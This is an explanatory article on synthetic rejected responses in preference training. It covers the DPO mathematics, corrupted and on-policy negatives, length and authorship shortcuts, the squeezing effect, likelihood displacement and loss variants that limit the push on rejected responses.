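# Synthetic Rejected Responses in Preference Learning: Corrupted Text, Length Bias, and On-Policy versus Off-Policy Negatives

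## What a rejected response is and how preference training uses it

Preference training comes late in the making of a large language model, when the model already writes fluent text and follows simple instructions. Developers use it to make the model produce good answers more often than mediocre ones. They take a prompt with two responses and label one response chosen and the other rejected. The prompt and its two responses form a preference pair. Training on many pairs raises the probability of the chosen responses relative to the rejected ones, whether a rejected response, also called a negative, is gibberish or a decent answer that narrowly lost.

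People originally compared the responses, but human judgments are slow and expensive, so developers have moved towards synthetic pairs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports that over 98% of the model's fine-tuning data was synthetic. A rejected response is synthetic if a rule or a model produced it to be the rejected one, or if it was labelled as rejected because of its source, without a human comparison.

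Suppose a user asks for three vegetarian dinners that take under 30 minutes. A good answer offers chickpea curry (25 minutes), a mushroom omelette (10 minutes) and black bean tacos (20 minutes). A developer who needs a rejected response to pair with it could shuffle its words, use a weaker model's answer, or sample answers from the model being trained until one contains a mistake. All three methods produce a valid preference pair, but the model learns different things from them because of how training uses the two responses.

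### From probabilities to preferences

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

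Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the response in order, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The product shrinks quickly as tokens are added (ten tokens at probability 0.5 each give about one in a thousand), so in practice people use its logarithm, which is a sum with one term per token. Even the shuffled dinner list has a tiny probability above zero, so training can raise or lower the probability of text that the model would almost never write.

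To learn from comparisons, one also needs a link between "this answer won" and some numerical score. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x, y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)$$

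Here $d$ is the first response's reward minus the second's, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response with a one-point advantage has a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point advantage raises that to 88%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

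The older way to use preference pairs is to train a separate reward model. This is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its parameters. Training adjusts it until chosen responses score above rejected ones, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, with $y_w$ the chosen response (the "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one (the "loser"). Reinforcement learning then improves the language model against these scores. The model writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and the updates maximise

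$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the model more as its probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Here, a rejected response helps train the reward model and affects the language model only through the reward model's scores.

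### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the known solution of the penalised objective. For a given reward $r$, the best possible model is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

so it takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would take a sum over every possible response, which is out of reach, but one can solve the equation for the reward and get $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The $Z(x)$ terms are identical and cancel, which leaves a loss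 made entirely of quantities that anyone with the two models can compute:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\beta c_w - \beta c_l)\big], \qquad c_w = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad c_l = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The log ratios $c_w$ and $c_l$ measure how far the log probability of each response has moved from its value under the reference model. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response, and $y_l$ is the rejected response. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the same model before training. $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. $\beta$ is the same coefficient as in the penalty, and developers set it by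 trial. A value of 0.1 is common, but NVIDIA searched values between 0.0003 and 0.003.

The implicit reward of a response is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. It is positive if the response has become more likely since training began and negative if it has become less likely. The reward margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Some developers use a variant that divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in the response. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) trained with this variant in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* because earlier work had found that it reduces length bias, the tendency to favour a response for its length.

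Before the first update, the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the standard loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the good dinner answer doubles in probability and the rejected one halves, the margin is $0.1 \times \log 4$, about 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626. The margin and loss are the same if the good answer's probability doesn't change and the rejected one's drops to a quarter, or if the good answer's halves and the rejected one's drops to an eighth. The last case occurs in practice. NVIDIA observed the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses falling together while the gap between them grew, even where the chosen responses were of high quality.

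Under DPO, the rejected response directly supplies half of the training signal. Each of its tokens enters the language model's loss without a separate reward model.

### On-policy, off-policy and stale samples

The source of a response also matters. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of training methods by this source. A response is on-policy if it comes from the current or a very recent version of the model being trained ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model that generates the outputs). It is off-policy if it comes from anywhere else, such as a person, another model, a mechanical edit, or an old version of the same model.

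A response can change from on-policy to off-policy during training without its text changing, because responses from older versions of the model count as off-policy. In the recipe that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reference model writes both responses and people label them. These pairs are on-policy at the first training step, when the model and the reference model are still the same. Each update then changes the model slightly but leaves the dataset as it was. After enough updates, the rejected responses are stale, meaning that they show the mistakes of an earlier version of the model. *SAIL* (2026), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, describes the same growing divergence between a changing model and data collected beforehand.

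Developers who reuse a public dataset start off-policy. As a partial remedy, Rafailov and colleagues proposed training the reference model to imitate the chosen responses before DPO begins, which brings the model closer to the data. In online AI feedback, a method by Guo and colleagues described in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current model instead writes two responses at every training iteration, and a second language model picks the better one. Most methods called on-policy DPO fall between these two approaches. They collect a batch of responses after each round of training, so *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls them only partially online.

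"Online" refers to whether responses are still being collected during training, which is separate from whether they are on-policy. A fixed dataset can start out on-policy, while new responses collected continuously from another model are off-policy.

### Six rejected answers to one prompt

The table illustrates the common sources of synthetic negatives, using the dinner request as an example. In each row, the chosen response is the good answer with the curry, the omelette and the tacos.

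| | Rejected response | How it comes about | Could a reader reject it without the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The good answer with its words shuffled | A program edits the text | Yes, it is not English |
| (b) | The good answer cut off after the curry | A program edits the text | Often, if the break shows |
| (c) | The good answer with a chicken dish in place of the omelette | A program or a model edits one item | No |
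| (d) | A fluent answer about vegan breakfasts | A model writes a flawed answer on request | No |
| (e) | A smaller model's answer | Its source decides the label | Often, by its style |
| (f) | The current model's own answer, with one 50-minute dish | The model in training makes a mistake | No, unless authorship gives it away |

Shuffling, cutting and swapping are forms of string corruption, the mechanical editing of a good text. They take almost no effort, though swaps need some care to stay plausible, and the "rejected" label is usually correct. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a paper on extracting information from pairs of narratives, used genuine errors by a small model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, as rejected responses where possible. When there was no suitable error, its procedure changed the correct answer as little as possible and took the wrong items from the same two narratives. Replacements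 make up the largest share of the dataset because an answer with one item replaced is about as long as the correct one, whereas an omission makes it shorter. By that reasoning, the chicken answer is a better negative than the cut-off one.

Asking a model to write a bad answer gives more control over the answer's flaws. In *Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026), a study of mental-health support, GPT-4.1 wrote deliberately poor replies to Reddit posts using a list of 11 unhelpful strategies, including emotional invalidation and misguided positivity. The researchers had first tried downvoted comments but found that votes reflected engagement more than relevance. A related approach keeps a model's first draft as the rejected response and has the model criticise and rewrite it to produce the chosen one. Gallego (2024), in *Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral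 Alignment of LLMs*, used this approach to make a model safer and found that about 18% of the rewritten answers failed the safety filter, so labels based only on how a response was produced can be wrong.

Labelling responses by model size carries the same risk, but it is still used at large scale. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes 200,000 prompts for which Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The team filtered only the chosen responses, on the intuition that an incorrect rejected response may provide a useful contrast. For a request as easy as three quick dinners, the small model may well give a good answer that is still labelled as rejected. NVIDIA had earlier compared responses from several models on each prompt and selected the best by checking against known solutions, asking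 a language model to judge, or using a reward model.

Researchers can collect a model's own mistakes by sampling its answers and checking them. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, sampled answers from a small Qwen3 model, tested each against the verifiable constraints in its prompt, and concentrated on answers that met some constraints and missed others, as the 50-minute dish does. The same model then wrote a corrected version, with hints from a stronger model. *Deep-Reporter* (2026), on generating long illustrated reports, paired about 8,000 human-curated working traces with the model's own attempts at the same tasks and treated the attempts as worse without checking them.

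### Fluency or intent

A reader can reject the shuffled answer without knowing what the user asked for. The chicken answer is a well-formed list of three dinners and fails only because the user wrote "vegetarian". The breakfast answer is an excellent response to another request. As Wang and colleagues write, "A rejected response in preference data is not always bad in itself."

The prompt $x$ appears in every term of the DPO loss, but the formula doesn't require the model to use it. Training can widen the margin through any property of the responses alone that separates chosen from rejected. Such a property is called a surface feature, and it is a shortcut when training relies on it instead of the intended quality. The table's last column is therefore less clear-cut than it appears, because the reader judged only one pair and training uses thousands. If the program always swaps in meat, avoiding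 the word "chicken" sorts every pair correctly, and a model could learn to avoid chicken even for users who never mentioned vegetarians.

Negatives from a fixed source can have the same problem. Curci and colleagues consider the case where one model writes all the chosen responses and another independently writes all the rejected ones. They show that a single yes-or-no feature then predicts the label with an accuracy of one half plus half the difference between the rates at which the two models show the feature. If the first model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the second in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 80% of the time. Real models are much easier to tell apart than that. In the data behind *Style over Substance* (2026), an audit of preference judgments about descriptions of emotion, a simple word-frequency classifier correctly identified which system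 wrote a text 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

Authorship can also confound training with on-policy negatives if the chosen responses come from another source. *Deep-Reporter* reports a final training loss of 0.024, which would correspond to a margin of about 3.7 if every pair had the same margin. The model had learned to separate the curated traces from its own almost perfectly, but the loss doesn't show whether it did so by quality or by authorship. Wang and colleagues avoid much of this problem by having one model write both the chosen and rejected responses.

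Trained systems appear to neglect the prompt only in part. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) deleted the question from the input of reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. When one of these models picked the best of 16 candidate solutions, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% with no selection. This small drop overstates the neglect, because a worked solution tends to repeat the numbers of its problem, and changing the numbers in the question disturbed the scores more than deleting the question did. As evidence against neglect, *Poolwise* (2026) reports that, given a response, reward models favoured its true prompt over randomly drawn ones 94 to 97% of the time, where chance is about 20%.

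But a random prompt is an easy contrast because it usually differs from the original in topic, not just in one requirement such as a time limit. To test a harder contrast, Wang and colleagues wrote a second prompt for each near miss that the "failed" answer did satisfy, which reversed the correct ranking of the two responses. Adding these reversed pairs to the training data raised accuracy under the second prompt from 6.8% to 62.3%. The initial accuracy was far below the 50% expected by chance because the model usually ranked the near miss lower even where it was the right answer, as if a 50-minute dish were still a fault for a user who had set no time limit.

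## What the mathematics says a negative teaches

The DPO loss falls whenever the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows, whichever property of the responses widens it. Under a few idealised assumptions, one can calculate how strongly training would favour each property. Real training departs from this calculation because every update that makes a rejected response less likely also changes the probabilities of other responses.

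### The best possible fit

Suppose that one source writes the chosen responses to a prompt, with probability $p(y)$ for each response $y$, and another source independently writes the rejected ones, with probability $q(y)$. Now take a pair of responses, $a$ and $b$, and remove the labels. Either the first source wrote $a$ and the second wrote $b$, which has probability $p(a)q(b)$, or it happened the other way round, which has probability $p(b)q(a)$. The chance that $a$ is the chosen response is therefore

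$$P(a \text{ is chosen}) = \frac{p(a)\,q(b)}{p(a)\,q(b) + p(b)\,q(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with $\log(p/q)$ in the place of the hidden reward. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so the best-fitting reward is

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + C(x)$$

where $C(x)$ is any number that depends only on the prompt. The reward measures how much more readily the first source writes a response than the second does. It reflects quality only to the extent that the two sources differ in quality.

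The reasoning is older than DPO. *Notes on Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling* (Dyer, 2014) describes a way to train a language model to tell real words from words drawn from a known noise distribution. With $k$ noise words for every real one, a word is real with probability $p/(p+kq)$, where $p$ and $q$ are its probabilities under the language model and the noise distribution. The log odds are $\log(p/q) - \log k$. *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) shows that the DPO loss is a special case of InfoNCE, a loss from the same contrastive family.

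To get from the reward to the trained model, one puts it into the closed-form solution behind DPO, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives for any reward. The result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose that one dinner list in ten breaks the 30-minute limit, among both the chosen and the rejected responses, and that this fault is unrelated to anything else in the lists. The ratio for the fault is one, so the trained model breaks the limit as often as the reference model did. The same is true of any such fault that is equally common in both sets, however serious it is.

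Under the same formula, a harmless habit can have a large effect on the model. In the earlier example, 90% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones use bullet points, so the ratio is 3 for responses with bullet points and 1/7 for those without. If the reference model uses bullet points half the time, the ideal model uses them about 95% of the time at $\beta = 1$. At the more common $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises both ratios to the tenth power, and the model uses bullet points almost always.

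If the rejected responses come from the reference model itself, then $q = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and at $\beta = 1$ the two cancel, leaving $\pi^* = p$. The model learns to write like the source of the chosen responses, which is the idea behind self-play fine-tuning (covered later). With a smaller $\beta$, training overshoots $p$. If 20% of the reference model's answers and 10% of the chosen ones contain a slow dish, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal model includes one in about 13,000 answers. The model can therefore learn to avoid a fault that some chosen responses contain, as long as the rejected ones contain it more often.

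These results depend on three assumptions. The two sources must produce their responses independently given the prompt. Any response one source can produce must also be possible for the other, since otherwise the ratio is zero or infinite. The model must have unlimited capacity and enough data and training to reach the best fit. Real datasets usually contain each pair only once, with one label, so a large model could fit every label with an ever-growing margin even where the true preference is close to even.

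String corruption breaks the first assumption because the program makes the rejected response out of the chosen one. The program also only turns good dinner lists into shuffled ones, never the reverse, so anyone who knows the procedure can tell with certainty which response in a pair is the original. The logistic function reaches a probability of one only at infinity, so the ideal margin is infinite, even for the subtle edit that replaces the omelette with chicken. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the ideal margin would be $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9. When the labels are certain, the loss keeps falling as training continues, and what the model learns depends on when the developer stops and on which features the model can change most easily.

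### How much each pair counts

Training moves the model's parameters a small step at a time in the direction that lowers the loss. For one pair with reward margin $m$, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

One term in the bracket makes the chosen response more likely, and the other makes the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(-m)$, which lies between zero and one, sets how much the pair counts. It equals 1/2 at a margin of 0, about 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.12 at 2 and 0.018 at 4.

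Every pair starts at margin 0, so the shuffled dinner list starts with the same weight as the fluent list with one 50-minute dish. The model would almost never have written the shuffled list, but that doesn't affect the starting weight because the margin measures only changes from the reference model.

The weights separate later in training. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 4 means that the gap between the two log probabilities has grown by 40. Because log probabilities add up over tokens, responses of 100 tokens need an average change of 0.4 per token to produce that growth. A pair that the model can separate by fluency reaches this margin quickly, and its weight is then about one twenty-eighth of what it was at the start. The weight multiplies the whole bracket, so the good answer's contribution shrinks by the same factor, and a developer who pairs an excellent answer with gibberish loses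 most of the excellent answer's value.

Several analyses of DPO argue that absurd negatives can do harm, although the weight alone might suggest that they are merely wasted. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, and Xiao and colleagues point out that the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. They argue that this is why the rejected response comes to dominate training. However, training changes the probabilities through the scores from which the model computes them, and the gradient with respect to those scores is bounded. That gradient still hardly shrinks when the rejected response has almost no probability left to lose.

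### The squeezing effect

At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, a gradient step of size one that lowers the probability of token $k$ reduces its logit by $1 - p_k$ and raises the logit of every other token $j$ by $p_j$. The largest increases therefore go to the other tokens that were already most likely.

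Take a vocabulary of only four tokens, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01.

| Token | Before | After one step pushing down D | After one step pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.683 | 0.439 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.253 | 0.442 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by less than 0.01 but raises A's by 0.083, more than ten times as much. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, even though neither was rejected. Pushing down A has a much milder effect. A loses its lead, and B, C and D all gain.

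In the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) calls this concentration on the most likely output the squeezing effect. Ren attributes it to improperly applied gradient ascent, which here means deliberately raising the loss on a rejected response. The effect doesn't require a language model, since Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, reproduced it in logistic regression, one of the simplest softmax classifiers.

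In DPO, the upward push on the chosen response can prevent squeezing, but only where the two responses share a context. If the chosen token B and the rejected token D follow the same text, the two pushes cancel for every other token. B's logit rises by one, D's falls by one, and B ends up with a probability of about 0.54. The responses share a context only up to the first token where they differ. After that, each rejected token follows text that isn't in the chosen response, and nothing at that position offsets the downward push. Because all contexts share the same parameters, the effects also spread to similar contexts.

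Mouiche and Bahi measured how log probabilities changed in Pythia-410M (410 million parameters) after DPO on Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of comparisons between assistant replies. The log probability of the rejected responses fell by 26.35 on average, as intended. But that of the chosen responses also fell, by 11.90, which makes them about 150,000 times less likely, while that of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.85. On the same dataset, the log probability of the chosen responses fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B and only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, so model size alone doesn't determine the effect.

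A shuffled dinner list consists largely of tokens like D, which the model would hardly ever write at that point, while the model's own list with a 50-minute dish consists mostly of tokens like A and B. Squeezing is therefore a mathematical reason to prefer rejected responses that the current model might produce. The reason is limited because the arithmetic doesn't show whether the tokens that gain probability are better than the one that loses it. Also, a response that starts out likely becomes unlikely if training pushes it down for long enough, and pushing it down further then causes the same squeezing.

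### When the chosen response loses too

Cho and colleagues show how little the DPO loss constrains the probability of the chosen response. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the values they use to plot the loss. If training lowers these to 0.04 and 0.001, the loss falls because the ratio between them rises from 4 to 40, even though nearly half of the total probability has moved to responses outside the pair.

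*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where chosen responses become less likely on average even though the loss is falling. The paper calls displacement benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, such as a rewording of the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Earlier explanations had blamed limited model capacity, multiple training examples or long responses. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen and rejected responses were one token each.

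The chosen token's probability fell in every run, by 0.21 to 0.96 at the worst point in training. When OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes". The results were similar without the usual imitation training beforehand, and with a related loss in place of DPO.

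This differs from the four-token example, where a chosen and a rejected token in the same context could not both lose probability, because the example treated each logit as able to change independently. In a real model, a token's logit is the inner product of a hidden embedding, which represents the text so far, and a vector that belongs to the token. An update that changes the hidden embedding therefore changes all the logits together.

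Training on a preference pair can raise the logit of an answer that contradicts both responses, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let the token vectors be fixed numbers on a scale from denial to agreement, with "Yes" at 2, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Preferring "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of their difference, $-1 - (-2) = +1$, which is towards agreement. A step of +1 lowers the logit of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, so the margin between them grows as intended, but it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 2. This happens because the subtraction cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common, and the small remainder points towards the opposite answer.

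For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that predicts how much a pair contributes to displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings before each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The score is zero if the two sums are equal and negative if the rejected response's sum points in a different direction. Higher scores mean more similar responses and more displacement. The derivation simplifies by treating hidden embeddings as parameters that training can set freely. Even so, in the preference datasets UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, the score identified the pairs that contributed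 most to displacement, while measures based on token-level cues did not.

When Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had moved probability away from the chosen refusals and towards answers that complied. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores before training prevented the drop.

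Making a rejected response by changing as little as possible leaves training few surface features to use, but it also risks displacement. The mathematics partly supports such edits. If only one dish in the good dinner list changes, both responses have the same tokens in the same contexts up to that dish, so the two pushes cancel exactly. After it, the same tokens follow slightly different text, and the pushes nearly cancel. But the two responses also have similar hidden embeddings, which is the condition for displacement, so Razin and colleagues recommend pairs that are sufficiently distinct. Given the squeezing effect as well, a rejected response can do damage by being too far from anything the model would write or too close to the chosen response.

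I would not conclude that small edits are always harmful. CHES depends on the model rather than on a count of shared words, so two lists that differ in one dish won't necessarily score highly. Displacement is also harmless if the probability moves to other good vegetarian dinners. A developer can compute the scores before training and remove only the highest-scoring pairs.

### Limiting the push on rejected responses

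Ren and Sutherland proposed training the model to imitate both the chosen and rejected responses in each pair before running DPO. This first step makes the rejected responses more probable, which helps because squeezing is worst when their probabilities are tiny. Ren's thesis calls this pipeline simple yet effective. When Mouiche and Bahi tried it on Pythia-410M, however, the chosen responses lost slightly more probability than under plain DPO, although unrelated responses lost less.

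Other researchers changed the loss. In Bounded-DPO, Cho and colleagues replace the rejected response's probability with a mixture,

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

with $\lambda$ between zero and one. Even if the model drives the rejected response to zero, the mixture stays at or above $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$, so there is a limit to what the loss can gain from the rejected side. Any further improvement has to come from the chosen response. In the example where the probabilities fell from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.04 and 0.001, the mixture at $\lambda = 0.5$ would be about 0.05. The chosen response would then be less likely than the mixture, having started out four times as likely, and the loss would rise instead of falling.

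For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response's probability never drops below $(1-\lambda)$ times its starting value as long as the loss keeps decreasing, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ it can at most halve. They also prove that the chosen response has a probability of one at the new loss's minimum. This corrects the direction of training, but a model that always gave the same answer would be of little use, so developers still have to stop well before the minimum. They report better results than existing methods in their experiments. The guarantees don't extend to datasets with several pairs per prompt.

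Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the push on a rejected response once it has become unlikely. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's log ratio by a gate

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[s - \tau]\big)$$

where $s$ summarises how likely the model currently finds the response's tokens, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the gate closes. In one version, $s$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, with $\tau = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 50$. The gate is then almost fully open at $s = 0.2$, half open at 0.10, and lets through about 8% at 0.05 and 1% at 0.01. A shuffled dinner list with a typical token probability of 0.01 would have hardly any influence from the first step. A second version bases $s$ on the least likely tenth of the tokens, so that a few very improbable tokens can't hide in a good average.

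The table shows changes in log probability since the start of preference training for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed, finite margin, and Cal-DPO ties the implicit rewards to fixed targets.

| Training method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Imitation of both responses, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
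| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, average token | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Plain DPO produces the largest margin and by far the most collateral damage, so a growing margin is a poor sign of healthy training. Gating reverses the drop in the chosen responses' likelihood here, and chosen responses became more likely with gating in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. In one of the eight, LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, plain DPO also made them more likely. Cal-DPO achieves nearly the same result without a gate, so much of the benefit may come from any change that stops the loss from rewarding ever larger margins.

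It is less certain that gating improves the answers. Mouiche and Bahi had GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compare answers from gated and ungated models, and the gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time in each of 32 comparisons. The comparisons used only 30 prompts, too few to tell 52% from an even split. They also share prompts and models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 32 independent comparisons would be.

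The most direct way to protect the chosen response is to add a term that rewards its likelihood, as in ordinary imitation training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the extra term, so the total push on the chosen response is $\beta\,\sigma(-m) + \alpha$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, which Cho and colleagues describe as common settings, DPO contributes 0.05 at the start and the new term contributes 1. DPO's contribution shrinks as the margin grows, while the new term's stays constant. In their plots of the loss, values of $\alpha$ up to 0.1 did not fix DPO's problem, 1 worked well, and 10 pulled the model far from the reference model. They also examined DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its starting probability, and found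 that the loss can still reach its minimum just by driving the rejected response's probability to zero.

Benchmark results suggest that a likelihood term helps where there is a correct answer to reproduce and may hurt in open-ended conversation. Xiao and colleagues compared DPO with CPO, a method that includes such a term. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B scored 46.9 with CPO and 38.7 with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to general instructions, it scored 8.1 with CPO and 15.5 with DPO. Mistral-7B showed the same reversal. CPO differs from DPO in more than this term, so the comparison doesn't isolate the term's effect. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that removing pairs with high CHES scores worked better than adding a likelihood term.

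Xiao and colleagues' own method, InfoPO, combines a likelihood term with a gentler treatment of the rejected response. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

As the rejected response's probability falls, the second term and its effect on the model both shrink without a separate gate. With this loss, Llama3-8B scored 49.1 on GSM8K and 26.6 on AlpacaEval 2, above both DPO and CPO. The trade-off between mathematics and conversation may therefore come from how the methods combine their terms rather than from protecting the chosen response.

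### Removing half of the signal

If pushing down rejected responses does so much damage, does training need to do it throughout? Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, split the DPO gradient into the part that raises the probability of chosen responses and the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback and recorded each finished model's answers to prompts from a different dataset. They then used checkpoints, copies of the model saved earlier in training, to calculate whether each part of the gradient was making those final answers more likely.

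Early in training, the chosen responses moved the model towards its final answers and the rejected responses moved it away. Later, these effects reversed. On new prompts from the training dataset, the chosen responses had most of the effect. Rejected responses seem to have shaped behaviour mainly on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, and only after training had gone on for some time.

Moving away from the final answers isn't necessarily harmful, since those answers may not be the best the model could have reached. To test whether it was, the researchers removed each half during the phase in which it opposed the final answers. In one experiment they trained on the chosen half alone from the start, up to step 3,000 for Pythia and step 120 for Qwen. In the other they ran standard DPO until step 6,000 for Pythia and step 180 for Qwen, then continued with the rejected half alone. Both changes made a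 judge model less likely to prefer the trained model's answers to those of the model before DPO. The first result shows that rejected responses improved the model even while they appeared to work against its progress, perhaps by keeping it from fitting the chosen responses too closely. The second result is less surprising, given the squeezing effect.

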